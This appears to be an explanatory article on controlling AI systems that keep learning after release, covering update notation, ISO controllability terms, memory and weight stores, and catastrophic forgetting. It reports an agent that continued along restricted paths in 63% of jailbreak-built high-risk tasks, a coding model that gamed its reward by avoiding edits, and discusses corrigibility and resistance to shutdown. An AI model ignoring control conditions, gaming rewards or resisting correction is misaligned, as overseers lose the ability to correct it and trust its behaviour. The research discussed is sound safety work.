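# Controlling AI systems that keep learning after deployment

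## Deployed systems that keep learning, and what it means to control them

Continual learning is learning from a sequence of experiences without retraining from scratch, while trying to keep what was learned before. It raises a question of control once the system is in use, because people other than its builders then also change it through their actions. A *deployed learner* is a system whose later behaviour depends on what it has encountered since release. One proposal for controlling such a system is to give it a *reasoning module*, a separable part that draws conclusions or makes plans and that people can inspect, replace or constrain separately from the rest of the system. Whether combining learning with a separate reasoning module gives designers more control or less depends partly on what "control" means, and people use the word loosely.

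The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. CodeBot is a language model, a neural network that produces text, including program code. *Training* uses large collections of existing code to adjust the numbers inside the network, called its *weights*. Usually the developer then freezes the weights, tests the result and *deploys* it, meaning that customers start to use it. CodeBot's output depends on both the weights and the *context*, which is the text the network is given at that moment (the request, the open files and the earlier turns of the conversation). The context disappears when the session ends, leaving the weights unchanged.

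Freezing a model has the large benefit that customers get the same system the testers examined, so test results remain valid until the next version. But a CodeBot trained in January has no information about a library released in March, and it will repeat a mistake on a team's code even after a hundred corrections.

If CodeBot learns from its work, its weights change a little each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, the weights differ from the ones the evaluators tested, even though the developer has released no new version, and the evaluators' report no longer describes the deployed network. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of a workshop series on trustworthy language technology, reports that Bakman and colleagues proved that testing a fixed model from the outside cannot guarantee its alignment after an update.

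Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs something close to the imaginary CodeBot. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and trains on which suggestions people accept or reject. Cursor releases new versions of it through the day. For Composer, another of its models, Cursor produces a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) every five hours from billions of tokens, or word fragments, of user interaction. This is perhaps halfway to CodeBot, because the weights change in jumps and staff could test each new checkpoint or hold it back.

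Definitions of "continual learning" vary. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the term only for changes to the weights, which excludes saved memories. The international standard vocabulary for AI (ISO/IEC, 2022) likewise defines it as incremental training during operation. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, also include what accumulates in the context and in stored files. Their broader definition is more useful for questions of control, because a note in a memory file can change what CodeBot does next month just as new weights can.

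### A state and a rule for changing it

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe all these systems with a few symbols. At any moment the system has an internal state $z$: its weights, stored memories, instructions, current context and anything else that shapes the next output. It receives an input $x$ and produces an output $y$, which it draws at random from a distribution $p(y \mid z, x)$. The environment returns feedback $r$, such as a rejected suggestion. An update rule then turns the old state into the new one. Using a single counter $t$ for turns, where their notation also tracks sessions, the rule looks like this:

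$$z_{t+1} = F(z_t, x_t, y_t, r_t)$$

A frozen system is the special case in which $z_t = z_0$ at every turn. The same question then has the same distribution of answers in June as in January, whoever asks it. If a system instead adapts to each user, two customers who bought identical CodeBots on the same day can have quite different ones by summer. The system also influences its inputs. A programmer's next request depends on the last suggestion, and an agent that picks its own tools partly determines its own inputs, so a small change in behaviour can alter the experience that produces the next change.

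Nothing in this formula stands for the designer. Control engineers conventionally write $u$ for the input that a controller chooses, and including it gives

$$z_{t+1} = F(z_t, x_t, y_t, r_t, u_t)$$

We add the term $u$ to the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues. It covers any deliberate change an authorised person makes to the state, such as deleting a memory, editing an instruction, switching learning off, or loading last week's weights, which is a form of *rollback*.

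How useful $u$ is depends on whether the designer can see enough of $z$ to know that something needs changing, and whether $u$ can move $z$ to the right place while $x$, $y$ and $r$ are also moving it. In a frozen system nothing else moves $z$, but in a CodeBot that updates on the reactions of thousands of programmers, $u$ is one of several influences and may well be a weak one.

Observing $z$ is itself hard because it has very many dimensions, most of which correspond to nothing recognisable in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise it in a *behavioural profile*, much as psychologists describe a person by traits instead of by life history. The profile covers capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). The summary loses information, and they accept that no profile fully predicts behaviour.

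### Knowledge and inference

A designer who wants to steer CodeBot may want to change its knowledge, or the inference by which it gets from that knowledge to a conclusion or an action. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines *knowledge* as abstracted information about objects, events, concepts or rules, organised for use toward some goal, and notes explicitly that the word does not imply understanding. It defines *inference* as reasoning from known premises to conclusions.

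Suppose CodeBot deletes a failing test. Its state may contain a false claim, such as that the team has retired the feature the test covers. The deletion would be sensible if the claim were true, so the repair is to correct the claim. But every fact in the state may be right, and CodeBot may still go from "this test fails" to "remove this test" because programmers in a hurry have accepted such deletions before. Correcting facts would not help in that case. A simple check is to put the right fact into the context and run the task again. If CodeBot still deletes the test, the inference is more likely to be the cause, but this is not certain because networks sometimes ignore what is in their context.

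The two overlap. ISO/IEC counts rules as knowledge, and divides knowledge into declarative (facts, rules and theorems) and procedural (the steps for reaching a goal). "Run the tests before committing code" is both a fact about how a team works and a step in CodeBot's planning. In a neural network, the same weights can encode facts, skills and habits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes the related safety point that the weights behind a model's refusals are not walled off from those behind its abilities.

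Pacchiardi and colleagues keep factual knowledge out of the behavioural profile because facts concern particular things, such as a customer's billing record, and no average over them describes how a system behaves in general. The distinction between factual knowledge and behaviour is therefore primarily about what a designer wants to change. Engineers can also try to build this distinction into the system by keeping facts in files and inference in a separate module.

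### Control in the engineering sense

The definitions in the table come from the draft text of ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023). ISO/IEC published the finished specification, TS 8200, in April 2024. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning in the ISO/IEC draft | In CodeBot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Monitoring output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any mismatch | A reviewer spots insecure suggestions and deletes the memory behind them |
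| Controller | An authorised human or other external agent that performs a control | An engineer at the vendor, or a customer's administrator |
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where a controller can apply controls | The memory file, or the switch for learning |
| Span of control | The subset of control points on which a controller can act for a specific purpose | For removing an outdated fact: the memory file and the retraining job |
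| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | A tested combination of weights and memories |
| Cost of control | The resources that a control uses up, and its effects on the outside world | Staff time, downtime, and the good lessons lost in a rollback |

Some of these definitions are harder to apply to a system that keeps learning. The ISO/IEC draft counts uncertain states as unsafe. After an unchecked update, nobody knows where CodeBot's new state will lead, so under a literal reading of the draft, that state is unsafe until someone finds out. This may be stricter than the drafters intended, but people must still either check updates or limit in advance how much an update can do.

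The draft also calls a state stable when the system's parameters and observable characteristics stay within some tolerance for a set period. Because a learning system's parameters are supposed to change, someone has to decide which parameters and characteristics may change, and by how much. The standard has a separate clause of requirements for continuous learning systems.

For a deployed system that keeps learning, *controllability* is the degree to which an authorised person can, with acceptable effort, observe the system's state, move it to an intended condition and keep it there. Keeping it there takes almost no effort if the system is frozen, but more if it is still learning.

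### Controllability and its neighbours

*Alignment* roughly means having the right aims, but the word is contested. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies several uses, including one in which an aligned system reliably carries out its users' tasks. The glossary in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. Alignment is thus a property of the system, while control also requires someone outside it who can intervene, so a well-intentioned CodeBot that nobody can switch off is aligned but uncontrollable.

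Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, offer some evidence that the two diverge in practice. They define controllability as a deployed system's ability to yield to explicit authority while it is running, by halting, changing course or respecting a limit when told to. They tested an agent built on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, on 900 high-risk tasks, each with a safety or control condition. The agent continued along the restricted path in 63% of the tasks, and two kinds of add-on safeguard reduced this only to 58% and 59%.

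These cases were deliberately hard, and jailbreak techniques helped generate them, so 63% is not an estimate of the failure rate in everyday use. The agent also received the control condition as text in its task prompt, so the result is good evidence that an aligned model may not obey, but much weaker evidence that an operator with a switch outside the model could not have stopped it. The definition is also too narrow for a deployed learner. CodeBot could halt on command every time even if nobody could restore it to its January state.

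A *corrigible* agent cooperates with corrective interventions, including shutdown and changes to its goals, even where it has incentives to resist. The term in this sense goes back to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. Their first condition, as Nayebi (2026) restates it, is that the agent shuts down willingly when someone presses the shutdown button. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), it is still an open question whether a system capable enough to resist can also be corrigible.

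Control depends both on a system's willingness to be corrected and on engineers' ability to correct it. A perfectly corrigible CodeBot with a bad habit in its weights is still hard to correct, because engineers have no reliable method for removing a single habit from the weights. Conversely, engineers can stop an uncooperative system by cutting its power, as long as the system cannot bypass the switch. In a system that keeps learning, the disposition to accept correction is itself part of $z$, so updates can erode it.

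*Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand what goes on inside a system. Understanding can lead to control, and *Out of Control* (2025) treats it as a layer that makes other controls possible. Interpretability can identify why a model fails, but it is not yet the usual way to control one. Alignment work still relies on further training and curating data, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) acknowledges.

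Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are about as open to study as a model can be, because most interpretability methods need direct access to the weights. But their developers cannot control the downloaded copies, which anyone who has them can retrain. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting spread of risk as irreversible.

A small model in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) puts alignment, interpretability and control side by side. Let $\theta$ be the right action. An AI with bias $b$, left entirely free, takes the action $\theta + b$, and the designer is unsure what $b$ is. Mean alignment is about how large $b$ is on average, and interpretability is about how widely the designer's uncertainty over $b$ spreads. If the designer's loss is the squared distance from the right action, the expected loss is

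$$E[b^2] = (E[b])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

Cutting the squared average bias by one unit is then worth as much as cutting the variance by one unit. To control the AI, the designer instead narrows the set of actions open to it, so that even a large $b$ can do only limited damage. This model holds $b$ fixed while the designer learns about it, but in a deployed system that keeps learning, $b$ can change with every update, so the designer's earlier findings about it can become outdated.

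### The hope and the worry

Learning gives designers a way to correct a system that is already in use. An engineer who finds CodeBot recommending a withdrawn library could fix this the same afternoon, without waiting for the next version. If engineers can make such updates precisely, users will no longer have to correct the same mistake repeatedly.

Experience after deployment can also change a system without anyone attacking it or intending the change. In an example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, most people who push back on CodeBot's refusals turn out to have legitimate reasons, so a CodeBot that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less. Tests run at release will not show this change.

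## Where a deployed system stores what it learns

Suppose a programmer is using CodeBot to write billing software and types, "This customer's invoices are in euros." CodeBot can keep that fact in its current context, in *external memory* (files or a database that it writes to now and reads in later sessions) or in its weights. Where CodeBot stores the fact largely determines who can see it, whose work it affects and how hard it is to remove.

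Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning based on these stores. In-context learning lasts for one session. Storage-based learning leaves the weights fixed but adds a store that persists after the session. Parameter-based learning changes the weights or how the agent's parts connect. The levels are not ranked, and real systems combine them.

### The current context

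Everything that happens in a session automatically goes into the context, whether or not anyone thinks it worth keeping. When CodeBot reaches the line of code that sets the currency, the programmer's sentence makes "EUR" a more likely continuation than "USD".

A few examples in the context can teach a model a new notation or a codebase's conventions, as Knoche points out in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* But the model loses what it learned when the session ends, so the user has to give the examples again in the next one.

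By January 2026 several companies offered context windows of one to two million tokens, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Two million tokens can hold about 25 novels, but not much recorded work. In *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, Epoch AI estimates that if an agent records its work as screenshots, a million tokens cover at most half an hour of computer use, and ten million cover about six hours. If text and audio are enough, around 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience. Long contexts also cost more to process, and accuracy can fall as they fill up.

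Anyone with the full transcript can read this store, though a user may not see the vendor's instructions or the model's hidden reasoning. Starting a new session clears the store, but the code CodeBot has already written stays in the repository. If CodeBot opens the file in a later session, it will find "EUR" there.

### External memory

External memory could store the euro lesson as a one-line note, an entry in an instruction file that CodeBot loads at the start of every session, or a step in a *skill*, which is a saved procedure for a recurring task, often with code attached. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the layer around the model the harness, and describes a shift from fixed sets of tools to skills that agents write for themselves and reuse.

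A deployed system can save a note when a user asks, save one without being asked, or summarise old conversations in a background process. ChatGPT does all three. It keeps saved memories and also draws on past chats that have no saved memory attached, according to *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você e corrigir informações* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that OpenAI added a memory system called "dreaming" in June 2026, which updates memories over time to keep them relevant.

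A stored note has no effect until software copies it into the context. The software usually includes short notes every time. For larger collections, it searches for passages that seem relevant to the request and adds only those, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The euro lesson can fail because CodeBot never writes it down, writes it down wrongly ("all invoices are in euros"), doesn't retrieve it when the programmer asks about billing, or retrieves it but uses it badly. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay finds that one model, Kimi K2.5, treats notes at the start of its context as important even when they are irrelevant to the task.

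Designers can intervene at those same places. An administrator can approve notes before CodeBot saves them, restrict which projects a note applies to, or log which notes CodeBot used in an answer. ChatGPT can display an icon listing the sources behind a personalised reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may omit some of what shaped the reply.

Removing a lesson from a deployed system can take more than deleting the stored note. ChatGPT users can read a summary of what the system remembers, overwrite part of it or tell the system not to mention something again. But deleting a memory does not delete the conversation it came from, or vice versa, so Exame advises deleting both. Files and connected apps can also hold the same information, according to *Neue Memory-Funktion* in the Austrian magazine Kosmo. If a user turns memory off but keeps the old chats, the system can derive the deleted lesson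 again once memory is turned back on. A temporary chat avoids this because it creates no memories.

### The weights

To put the lesson into the weights, engineers need examples from which a training program can calculate an error. Writing $\theta$ for the weights and $L$ for the error, the basic step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets how far each step moves the weights in the opposite direction. After enough steps, CodeBot might write "EUR" for this customer with nothing about euros in its context. But CodeBot uses the same weights for every other task, so the change may spread to customers who pay in dollars, or damage older abilities.

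One way to limit the change is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than $W$. Engineers can keep a separate addition for each customer, which is much easier to remove later if they have not merged it into the base model. Transformer compares these additions to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but will not turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

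Cursor's Tab model is probably the clearest reported case of a product that learns this way. In a simplified version of the scheme that Jain (2025) describes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

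$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Training for reward therefore teaches Tab to make no suggestion when it estimates that the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The training method, a policy gradient, makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they earned a low one. It needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025 that cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

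Tab learns when people in general want a suggestion. It would be a poor place to store the euro lesson, because one customer's currency is a tiny part of the signal from hundreds of millions of requests. If Tab did learn it, the lesson would also affect programmers who have no connection to that customer.

Engineers mostly infer what a model has learned from its behaviour, because they cannot read it directly from the weights. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that when Cursor trained Composer on user reactions, the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since the reward did not penalise code it had not written. Engineers saw through monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward.

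Engineers can undo a weight change by loading an earlier checkpoint, at the cost of any good lessons learned since.

What users tell a system can also reach its weights more slowly, through ordinary retraining. ChatGPT has one setting for what the system remembers about a user and another for whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models. Turning off one does not change the other, so a user who deletes every memory may still be contributing conversations to the training of a future model.

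### Research methods for changing weights during use

*Test-time training* adjusts weights while the model is reading. A standard model looks back over its whole context for each new token, which gets slower as the text grows. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues instead let their three-billion-parameter model look back only over a recent window, and trained some of its weights on the text as it went by, as *Learning Long Context at Inference* explains. The procedure, TTT-E2E, works like this:

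1. The model reads a block of text and predicts each next token.
2. The prediction errors produce a gradient, and the program updates part of the network.
3. The model reads the next block with the updated weights, which now carry some information from text outside the window.

The developers first train the starting weights so that such updates will help. In their tests, the model's predictions improved with longer contexts about as much as those of a model with full attention, and it ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at retrieving one exact detail, such as a currency code, from a long text. TTT-E2E also starts each new text from the original weights, so what a system stores in its weights can be as temporary as what it holds in context.

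SEAL (self-adapting language models), by Zweiger and colleagues, is a method meant to make lasting changes to a model. Given a new passage, the model writes its own training material, such as restatements of the passage and consequences that follow from it. For the euro lesson, it might write "a dollar sign on this customer's invoice is an error." A program trains the model on this material and then tests it with questions, without showing it the passage. The model is rewarded for material that leads to better answers, so over many rounds it gets better at writing its own lessons. On one question-answering test, accuracy rose from 33.5% after training on the passages alone to 47.0% with SEAL's material. The model still got more than half the questions wrong, and a note in the context would be a far more reliable way to supply a single fact. Training on new passages also tended to erode what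 the model had learned from earlier ones.

Google researchers have tried making different parts of a network learn at different speeds. Their Titans design attaches a small memory network to a larger, frozen one. Only the memory network updates, and it changes more when the input is surprising. *Nested Learning*, which Google published in November 2025, extends this idea by treating a model as a set of learning problems inside one another, each with its own update rate. Fast parts adapt to the current text, while slow parts change rarely and so retain older knowledge. A test model built this way, called Hope, predicted text better than comparable standard models at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The design might help with control because engineers could in principle freeze or inspect parts with different update rates separately, though good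 text prediction does not show that they can.

A more recent experiment removes the training step. Fan, Liu and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly, according to *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), in The Rio Times. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model submitted three edits and withdrew five in that series of eight reported sessions. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. No one had independently replicated the work when the article appeared, and the researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

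### Bounded and legible updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (Subramani et al., 2026) uses two distinctions that apply whether a system stores what it learns as text or in its weights. People often treat the choice between text and weights as the main safety question about learning after release. The post is part of *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence on the online forum LessWrong about agents built on large language models (LLMs).

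Updates are *unbounded* if they can take an agent arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that the developer tested before release, and *bounded* if something limits that distance. They are *legible* if people can read what the agent has learned, and *opaque* if they cannot. Both distinctions are matters of degree. Subramani and colleagues think the risks are much more severe when updates are both unbounded and opaque, because overseers cannot detect a change in the agent's goals by reading what it has learned, or simply delete the memories that caused the change.

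A short text file of notes is legible and fairly bounded, since deleting it restores the tested system. A LoRA adapter is opaque, but its small size limits it somewhat, and engineers can detach it. Months of retraining on user behaviour can be both opaque and unbounded. External memory is not always legible. For example, a method called Cartridges stores documents as internal network values instead of words, although it may still be clear which document each set of values came from.

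If CodeBot saves its lessons as readable text, a filter can check both what CodeBot was shown and what it kept, such as "invoices in euros". But text is also easy to copy, which may make it easier for unwanted aims to spread between agents.

A good bound on updates is hard to specify, because limiting their size does not reliably limit their effects. The Rio Times reports that in a November 2026 experiment by Takehi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the model's weights. That change was a repair, but an equally small one could make a model worse. A length limit on notes has the same weakness, since "skip the tests when we're in a hurry" fits under any reasonable limit. A useful bound would have to apply to behaviour, which is much harder to measure than size.

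Text can become harder to read over time. HunterJay proposes training models to write short, useful memories, and acknowledges that this could push them towards dense notes that people struggle to read. Weights, meanwhile, may become easier for machines to read. *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, in the Hindustan Times, reports a claim by Takehi and colleagues that Astra worked out from a network's weights alone that the network had been trained to play the video game Pong. The networks in these experiments were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and anyone relying on Astra's reading of them would have to trust Astra.

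### Does serious learning need weight changes?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks text memory cannot do everything that weight changes can. If it could, designers could simply choose text, which people can read. His argument concerns *open-ended* learning, by which he means inventing a new field, then further fields on top of it, without human help. He doubts that LLMs can do this at all, but claims that if they can, it will require continual changes to the weights. He also warns readers of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* not to conclude from it that LLMs are dumb or could never lead to superintelligence.

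In the discussion below that post, Byrnes offers a thought experiment. Train a model on data with all linear algebra removed, put linear algebra textbooks in its context, and ask it to solve hard problems that the books do not cover. He predicts that it will fail, for these reasons:

1. The ideas depend on each other. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication.
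2. The model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Within a pass, later layers cannot send information back to earlier ones, so there is a limit on how many ideas it can build on one another.
3. Writing notes does not remove the limit, because on the next pass the notes are just more text, and the model meets them with the same weights as before.

A human student with the same books would do better because her brain changes as she reads, and after some weeks the sentences start to make sense.

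The main objection in the thread is to the third step. When a model writes down an idea, the output of its last layers becomes input to its first layers, so a long series of notes allows many more reasoning steps than a single pass. A model might learn to write explanations that suit it well, and to try another when one fails. Byrnes replies that no explanation could get an untrained model to understand eigenvectors in a single pass. The main disagreement is over whether good notes can turn a hard idea into something that the early layers recognise quickly. The experiment would help to settle this, but according to Byrnes nobody has run it. His first two steps seem sound for a single pass. The third, a prediction about what models can learn to do with notes, is the least certain.

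HunterJay defends text memory for a more modest purpose, which is learning a job. At the end of each task, the model writes brief notes that it will always load and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens, a task needs half of them, and the model does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of notes from each. The notes then fill the remaining space in

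$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

At 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days. By then a new model may be available to inherit the notes and compress them. HunterJay made up these numbers to illustrate how much room there is. They show only that the notes would fit, not that a model can pick the right things to write down and use them well later. HunterJay thinks models have been poor at both but are improving.

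These positions are partly compatible. Even on Byrnes's account, text should work for the euro lesson and for most facts about a customer or a codebase, because they use concepts that CodeBot already has. Subramani and colleagues likewise think bounded, legible updates may be enough for most on-the-job learning, but that the hardest research might need unbounded changes to the weights. They expect, though they are unsure, that companies would mostly keep agents with unbounded updates internal and release tested snapshots of them.

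Some experimental evidence suggests that the two stores suit different kinds of knowledge. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology invented events set between 2030 and 2035 and trained models on articles and questions about them, the business magazine Inc. Russia reports. With their method, called Synapse, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly, against 53.73% with an alternative method. The advantage was especially clear on questions that linked several events. But the retrained models were sometimes worse at exact values, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and for those an ordinary database search worked better. These were controlled tests on fictional events, so they are weak evidence of what happens over months of updates from real use. Still, they support keeping a customer's currency in a file, even if some broader understanding of the customer's business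 belongs in the weights.

### What products do as of late 2026

Text memory is now a mass-market feature. Google's Gemini, like ChatGPT, draws on earlier conversations, and some Gemini features also use Gmail, Photos and Search, according to Exame's *A nova fronteira da IA não é responder perguntas* (2026). Google has also built tools for importing memories from other AI apps, so a lesson can outlast the product that recorded it. Coding agents use shared instruction files and skills. For example, several copies of Anthropic's Claude Code working on one task can read the same file, so one line about euros would reach all of them.

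Frequent weight changes are rarer in products and occur mostly in narrow ones, such as Cursor's coding models. In June 2026 MVTec, which makes industrial vision software, announced a feature for adapting its models to changing production conditions (Automation World, *Deep Learning Software Upgrade*, 2026).

As of December 2025, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that rewrites its own weights through everyday use, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025). The 2026 launches from OpenAI and Google described here extended memory and did not change this. TTT-E2E, SEAL, Nested Learning, Synapse and direct self-editing are still at the research stage.

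The table compares the stores as products and experiments currently use them.

| Store | Readability | Reversibility | Reach | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | High for anyone with the full transcript; users may not see hidden instructions or reasoning | Easy: start a new session, though files the agent has changed stay changed | One session | One to two million tokens in the longest windows of early 2026 |
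| External memory | High for text, low for stored network values | Easy for one note; harder for a lesson that also survives in old chats or files | One user, or everyone who shares the store | Very large on disk, but only what fits in the context can affect an answer |
| Weights | Very low; engineers mostly infer changes from behaviour | Hard for one lesson; loading an old checkpoint also removes later lessons | Every user of that copy, on every task | Large but hard to measure; exact details are less reliable, and new lessons can damage old ones |

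## Catastrophic forgetting and the methods that limit it

Suppose CodeBot writes good Java, and a large customer switches to another language, Go. The vendor's engineers train CodeBot on thousands of Go examples. Its Go improves, but it now makes errors in Java that it did not make before. *Catastrophic forgetting* is this sharp loss of earlier abilities or knowledge when a network trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, when neural networks were tiny, and called it catastrophic interference.

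Language models forget too. Hou and colleagues describe experiments by Luo and colleagues on continual *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as the training went on, and among models with one to seven billion weights, the larger ones lost more. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025) write in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* that large pretrained models are less prone to forgetting. These claims are compatible, since a model can forget less than older networks did and still forget too much for a product.

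### How a new task damages an old one

Write $L_{\text{old}}$ for CodeBot's error on Java and $L_{\text{new}}$ for its error on Go. Training on Go applies the usual gradient step, $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$, which has no term for Java. For a small step, the effect on Java is approximately

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

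If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and learning Go also improves CodeBot's Java. This can easily happen, because both languages have loops and functions. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the Java error grows. If the weights start at the best point for Java, $\nabla L_{\text{old}}$ is zero and the first steps do almost no harm. After that, the damage grows roughly with the square of how far the weights have moved. It grows much faster in some directions than in others, because CodeBot's Java depends heavily on some weights and hardly at all on others.

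Ordinary training avoids most of this forgetting by shuffling Java and Go examples together, so that the gradient reflects both. But a deployed learner gets its data in the order its users supply it.

Engineers could prevent this kind of forgetting by never changing the weights, but then CodeBot would not learn Go. Researchers call the ability to keep old knowledge *stability* and the ability to learn new things *plasticity*. Every method for limiting forgetting trades one against the other to some degree.

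### Measuring forgetting

The usual measure, which Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, also use, compares each old task's best earlier score with its score now. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the score on task $j$ after training stage $k$, and let $K$ be the latest stage. Average forgetting is

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\Big(\max_{j \le k<K} a_{k,j} - a_{K,j}\Big)$$

Suppose CodeBot learns Java, then Go, then the database language SQL. Its Java score is 80 after the first stage, 72 after the second and 60 after the third. Its Go score is 75 after the second stage and 70 after the third. The Java score has fallen by 20 points and the Go score by 5, so average forgetting is 12.5 points.

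A low forgetting score can be misleading, because a system that learned nothing would also get one. Repeated training can also make a network harder to train. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical systems, therefore recommends reporting retention and new learning separately.

A high forgetting score can also be misleading. According to Hou and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that some measured forgetting is *spurious*, meaning that the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task, and engineers can recover the lost performance. Freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevented spurious forgetting. So when CodeBot's Java score falls by 20 points, engineers should check whether a little retraining restores it before they conclude the knowledge is gone.

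A model's scores on old tasks can also fall without further training. Bell and colleagues distinguish *task-shift* forgetting, where new training overwrites old knowledge, from *time-shift* forgetting, where the world changes and a static model becomes less accurate. Freezing CodeBot would prevent training on Go from degrading its Java, but its Java could still become outdated when a new version of the language is released.

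### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is to put old examples back into the training data. Engineers keep a sample of Java tasks, and the training program mixes some into every batch of Go examples, so the gradient again includes a term for Java. If they cannot keep real examples, they can train a generator to imitate them. Gradient Episodic Memory, a related method by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, uses stored examples to check each update. If an update would increase the error on old tasks, the program changes the update's direction to reduce the conflict.

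Replay can limit forgetting in fairly large models. Hou and colleagues report that Ibrahim and colleagues trained models of 405 million and 10 billion weights on new collections of text, mixing in a small share of the original data and raising the learning rate again at the start of the new training. The models lost very little performance on the original kind of text.

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rates replay's storage demands as high and its training demands as medium, with no extra delay for users. It also lists privacy as an unresolved problem. CodeBot's replay buffer would contain customers' code, and a customer who deletes a project presumably expects the vendor to delete that project's code from the buffer too.

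The amount of material to rehearse also grows with the system's experience. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that modern models go through several rounds of training for different purposes, so engineers would need old data from each round. A skill missing from the rehearsed sample gets little direct protection.

### Penalising changes to important weights

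*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, needs no old data during new training. After CodeBot has learned Java, the program saves its weights $\theta^*$ and estimates how important each one is. The importance $F_i$ of weight $i$ comes from the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the model's predictions on the old task respond to a small change in that weight. In practice, the program averages squared gradients over old examples. It then trains on Go with a penalty for moving important weights:

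$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, as a spring would, and pulls harder on the important weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the pull.

Take a network with only two weights. The best point for the old task is $(0, 0)$, with $F = (10,\ 0.1)$, so the old task depends mostly on the first weight. The new task would be best served by $(1, 1)$:

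$$L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2\right], \qquad L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10\,\theta_1^2 + 0.1\,\theta_2^2\right)$$

Without a penalty, training ends at $(1, 1)$, where the new loss is 0 and the old loss is 5.05. With the penalty, setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives

$$(\theta_i - 1) + \lambda F_i \theta_i = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_i = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda F_i}$$

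For $\lambda = 1$, the first weight stops at $1/11 \approx 0.09$ and the second at $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$. This reduces the old loss by more than 98%, to about 0.083, but raises the new loss from 0 to about 0.417.

| $\lambda$ | First weight | Second weight | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.05 | 0 |
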